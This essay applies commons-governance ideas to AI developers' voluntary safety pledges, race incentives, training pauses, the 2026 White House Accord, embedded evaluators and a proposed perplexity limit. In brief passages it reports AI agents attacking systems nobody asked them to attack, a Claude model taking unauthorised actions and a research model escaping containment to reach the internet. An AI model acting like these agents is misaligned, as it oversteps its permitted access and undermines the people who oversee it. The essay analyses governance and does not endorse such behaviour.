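Writers who apply Ostrom's principles to AI mostly address a different problem. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) considers how communities might own or manage data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy together. His examples include cooperatives whose members control their pooled data, and language models that researchers built together on public supercomputers. He argues that a dataset is still a commons, even though copying it leaves the original intact, because the capacity to host and maintain it is limited.

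The principles fit projects such as data cooperatives fairly well, because a cooperative has to decide who belongs, what members must contribute and what happens to those who only take. Two companies that own their models separately and promise each other not to train a more dangerous one have none of these decisions to make together. Garrido-Merchán's scheme covers monitoring and sanctions only among people who manage something together, and it does not address a rival's temptation to win a race.

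*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the principles within organisations, to keep employees and AI agents working towards the organisation's goals. It illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The paper is not about pacts between companies either, but it bears on them indirectly because a developer's promise, like the Soviet Union's on whaling, could fail if its staff or its AI agents gain from ignoring it.

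Gan uses a model to suggest one way shared ownership could slow the race. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would move at the pace set by the common rule. Gan concedes that companies actually publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

### Is there a dilemma at all?

Some sceptics doubt that developers would gain by defecting. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the technology anyway. If racing is likely to destroy the winner too, it may be a bad choice even when others race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the hazard is above the upper limit, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

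*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its main case, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that loses without a catastrophe still keeps part of the benefit, so it may prefer losing to taking that chance if the winner's advantage is small.

The opposite conclusion follows if being second is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal players in a winner-takes-all race. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy a system that does more harm than good, and smaller disasters along the way do not deter them. Making developers pay for the harm they cause, or share the prize, could remove the incentive to deploy such a system.

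A developer's incentive to race therefore depends largely on how dangerous it believes the technology to be and how much it fears coming second. With the numbers used earlier for Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that put the yearly risk at 2% would want to race, while one that put it at 30% would have reason to slow down even if its rival did not. Both might sign the same agreement, but the first would be much more likely to break it. Whaling nations also disagreed about the danger to whale stocks, but they had decades of catch records to argue over, whereas developers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

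## What AI developers have agreed and how they have kept it

By December 2026, AI developers had signed three sets of shared, voluntary safety commitments. They promised to test and secure their models and to tell the public about them, but they did not agree on a common limit on what anyone may build.

| Commitments | Companies | Main promises | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report their limits | Nobody | None |
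| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, hold back models that are too risky | Nobody; companies report on themselves | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor that each company chooses | None |

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House, and nine other companies joined later. The promises included testing new models for dangers before release and protecting unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards.

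*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. The average score was a little over half of the possible points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. However, the scores count only what companies had made public, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero. The results therefore measure openness at least as much as compliance.

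The Seoul commitments came closer to a catch limit. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 that set the threshold at which it would treat a risk as intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. But each company chose its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had reached it.

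Twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare them with risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The scores measure how good the promises were, not whether the companies kept them.

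Disputes about compliance have mostly concerned late documents. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on each model, so it's hard to say who was right.

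### Policies that depend on rivals

Companies also write their own safety policies, and some of these depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

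This clause is a written form of conditional cooperation. Requiring the company to confirm the facts first offers some protection against the kind of misunderstanding that set the crews in Persichina's model against one another. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could allow all the others to lower their standards.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that pausing alone would help nobody while competitors continued. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, the company would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it was well ahead of its rivals.

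That condition may not apply often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like this would allow both to go ahead.

The revision is hard to call defection, because Anthropic had written the promise itself and changed it openly. It was more like a fisher giving notice and leaving an agreement than one secretly landing fish at night. Rivals could see the change and respond. The case is less clear under the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and other companies promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. The commitments allow companies to update their frameworks, but a company that weakened its threshold every time a model approached it would defeat the purpose of the promise while keeping to its wording.

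Employees and customers, rather than rivals, may have the best reason to complain. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Someone who took a job because of the pause promise relied on it, even if no competitor did.

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei made another conditional pledge. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. Outsiders also can't tell when a company's beliefs have changed, so this pledge is even harder to check than one that depends on a rival's behaviour.

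### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or halt it for a while. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company faced intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

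Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

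*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

None of them named a speed, a date or a model that they would not build. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it would otherwise have gone, so outsiders could not tell if it broke this promise. Other crews on the lake would have the same trouble checking a crew that promised only to catch less than it could have.

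Others doubted the motives behind the endorsements. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the plan was an attempt to capture the regulators. The Chinese newspaper *China Daily* called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

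### A lawsuit over the agreement

Six days after the endorsements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

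*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver from competition law. Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

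Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. If a court agreed with them, each developer could still show restraint, but none could safely ask the others for restraint in return, and commons agreements depend on that exchange.

The suit also gives the companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, so the easiest defence may be that four people only expressed similar opinions on the same day. A precise limit with monitoring and penalties would be better for safety but much harder to defend in court.

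Not all critics of coordination want faster development. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI could kill everyone if private, self-serving agreements governed its safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules, protected by an antitrust waiver.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

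1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The company also has to ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

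The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

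The Accord does not limit speed or capability. It is like an agreement among the crews on the lake to weigh their fish and hire someone to check the scales, with no limit on the catch. That is still useful, since a later limit would need the scales. But each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits while holding themselves to very different standards.

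On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to judge whether the signatories are keeping the Accord.

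### Pauses and new models

Some companies had already slowed parts of their work before the September essay. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run was also still on hold at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). About 150 of its product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before its members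 could return.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause began eight days after Altman's endorsement, but it was also a response to a fault in the company's containment. Although the pause delayed some work, OpenAI would probably have paused without any agreement.

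OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

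These releases broke no agreement, because nobody had promised to stop releasing models. They are also weak evidence about pace, since a company that releases a model in October has done much of the work earlier. Still, a competitor that saw four Gemini models in five weeks could easily have concluded, despite the tactful wording of the endorsements, that Google wasn't slowing down.

Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is half of a typical lead, if that lead is three months. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its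 alignment, and that no security incident had caused it. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are moving there too.

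### The proposals of 30 November

The same essay proposes legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety.

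Amodei also wants to slow the use of AI to build its successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, every company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. Adopting a shorter wait is roughly how a conditional cooperator might behave while waiting for others to join.

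A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. These limits could change as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave the September pause as an example of a decision that set the company back against its competitors.

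This is the position of Levi's taxpayer, who will pay but doesn't want to be the only one. A company that wanted credit for a pause it needed anyway would write the same thing. Either way, OpenAI has identified a real gap. A developer that can't see its rivals' standards has to guess them, and under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a rival's lower standards could be a reason for OpenAI to relax its own.

The two companies now agree on much, including thresholds that rise only with better safeguards, but they differ over enforcement. Amodei argues that only law can ensure that everyone complies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Neither proposal binds any other company.

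### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the observers on Soviet whaling ships. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic's example, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

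An early review suggests that outsiders can learn things a company might prefer to play down. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to study its internal data and interview its staff. Although Anthropic was calling for a slower pace, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

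But the evaluators depend on the companies for access. Mowshowitz, who praises the original commitment, writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution describes the arrangement as voluntary and controlled by the company until the measures are firm and public. If a company can withdraw an evaluator's access, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. Valencia's farmers had no such power over the neighbours who watched their gates.

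Evaluators at two companies also tell those companies little about the others. OpenAI could know whether Google keeps comparable standards only if someone examined both companies and reported the findings in comparable terms.

### A measure of progress that outsiders can't check

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. On 22 November Pachocki published the company's internal perplexity figures and suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

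OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in the models' training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely continuations to about 2.1. Because the differences are small, a limit on this scale would need precise measurement.

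The measure also covers only the first stage of training, and many recent gains came from later stages that teach models to reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although nearly three years separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

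Scores are hard to compare between companies too, because models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data. OpenAI's figures come from private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its own model on the same test data. If so, at least one rival can use the test, but the public cannot verify Microsoft's result either.

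A binding limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weak, whereas they usually want them to look strong. A developer might leave some code out of the first stage of training to get a worse score on OpenAI's test, then teach the model to program later. The Soviet whalers' habit of reporting undersized females as males suggests that people quickly learn to misreport when the rules reward it.

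The proposal does not yet specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes, citing Reuters. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors now have a clearer picture of its progress. It was also a modest step towards the Accord's promise of common standards.

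### What a broken promise costs

None of the shared commitments carries a fine, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from damage to a company's reputation. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. But this rewards good behaviour rather than penalising breaches, and it works only for practices that outsiders can see.

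The punishment for weakening a promise looks mild. The Next Web lists Anthropic's weaker pledge among the company's apparent contradictions in 2026, along with its call for an industry slowdown and its release of a powerful model it had first withheld. In November, nine months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors evidently didn't shun the company, though it might have raised even more if it had kept its promise.

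Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false public promise about safety could count as deception. Officials would have to show that the promise was definite enough to break and that it mattered to customers. That would be hard with a phrase as vague as "slower than it otherwise could be."

State laws are more specific. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A New York law with similar aims takes effect in January 2027. The publicity from a violation would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, since $1 million is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in November.

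These laws can make voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. The wording of a published framework can also be disputed. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

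### Restraint at a cost, or promises that cost little

The best evidence that the companies are sincere is what they gave up when nobody could force them to. Anthropic delayed its next model for at least six weeks in a close race, though no incident had prompted it to, and held back new releases soon after its stock-market flotation. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models, published figures that help its competitors, and decided against a flotation in 2026 because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. Sacks had dared the two companies to act without waiting for the government, and by this standard they have at least begun to do so.

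Sceptics can argue that the companies did much of this to fix their own problems. Both companies' summer pauses and OpenAI's pause in September followed failures to control their own models, which could have harmed the companies as well as the public. Anthropic announced its delay after it had released a new model, and its smaller experiments continued. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the delay was not a great sacrifice. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of legislation that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

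The slowdowns also look small compared with how much the work has sped up. If Anthropic kept working twice as fast as a year earlier but lost six full weeks, it would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before. That is slower than it could have gone, as Altman's definition requires, but few people outside the industry would call it slow.

A developer also gives up little by calling for regulation, and could profit from it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers would let established firms with large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. But Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. A firm that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

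Both readings may be true of the same company, since its leaders can be frightened of the technology and still choose the precautions that burden them least. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its essay, especially if Google or OpenAI releases a clearly stronger model before then. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes losing its lead a reason to go ahead, while Amodei's promise of 30 November makes unfinished safety work a reason to wait.
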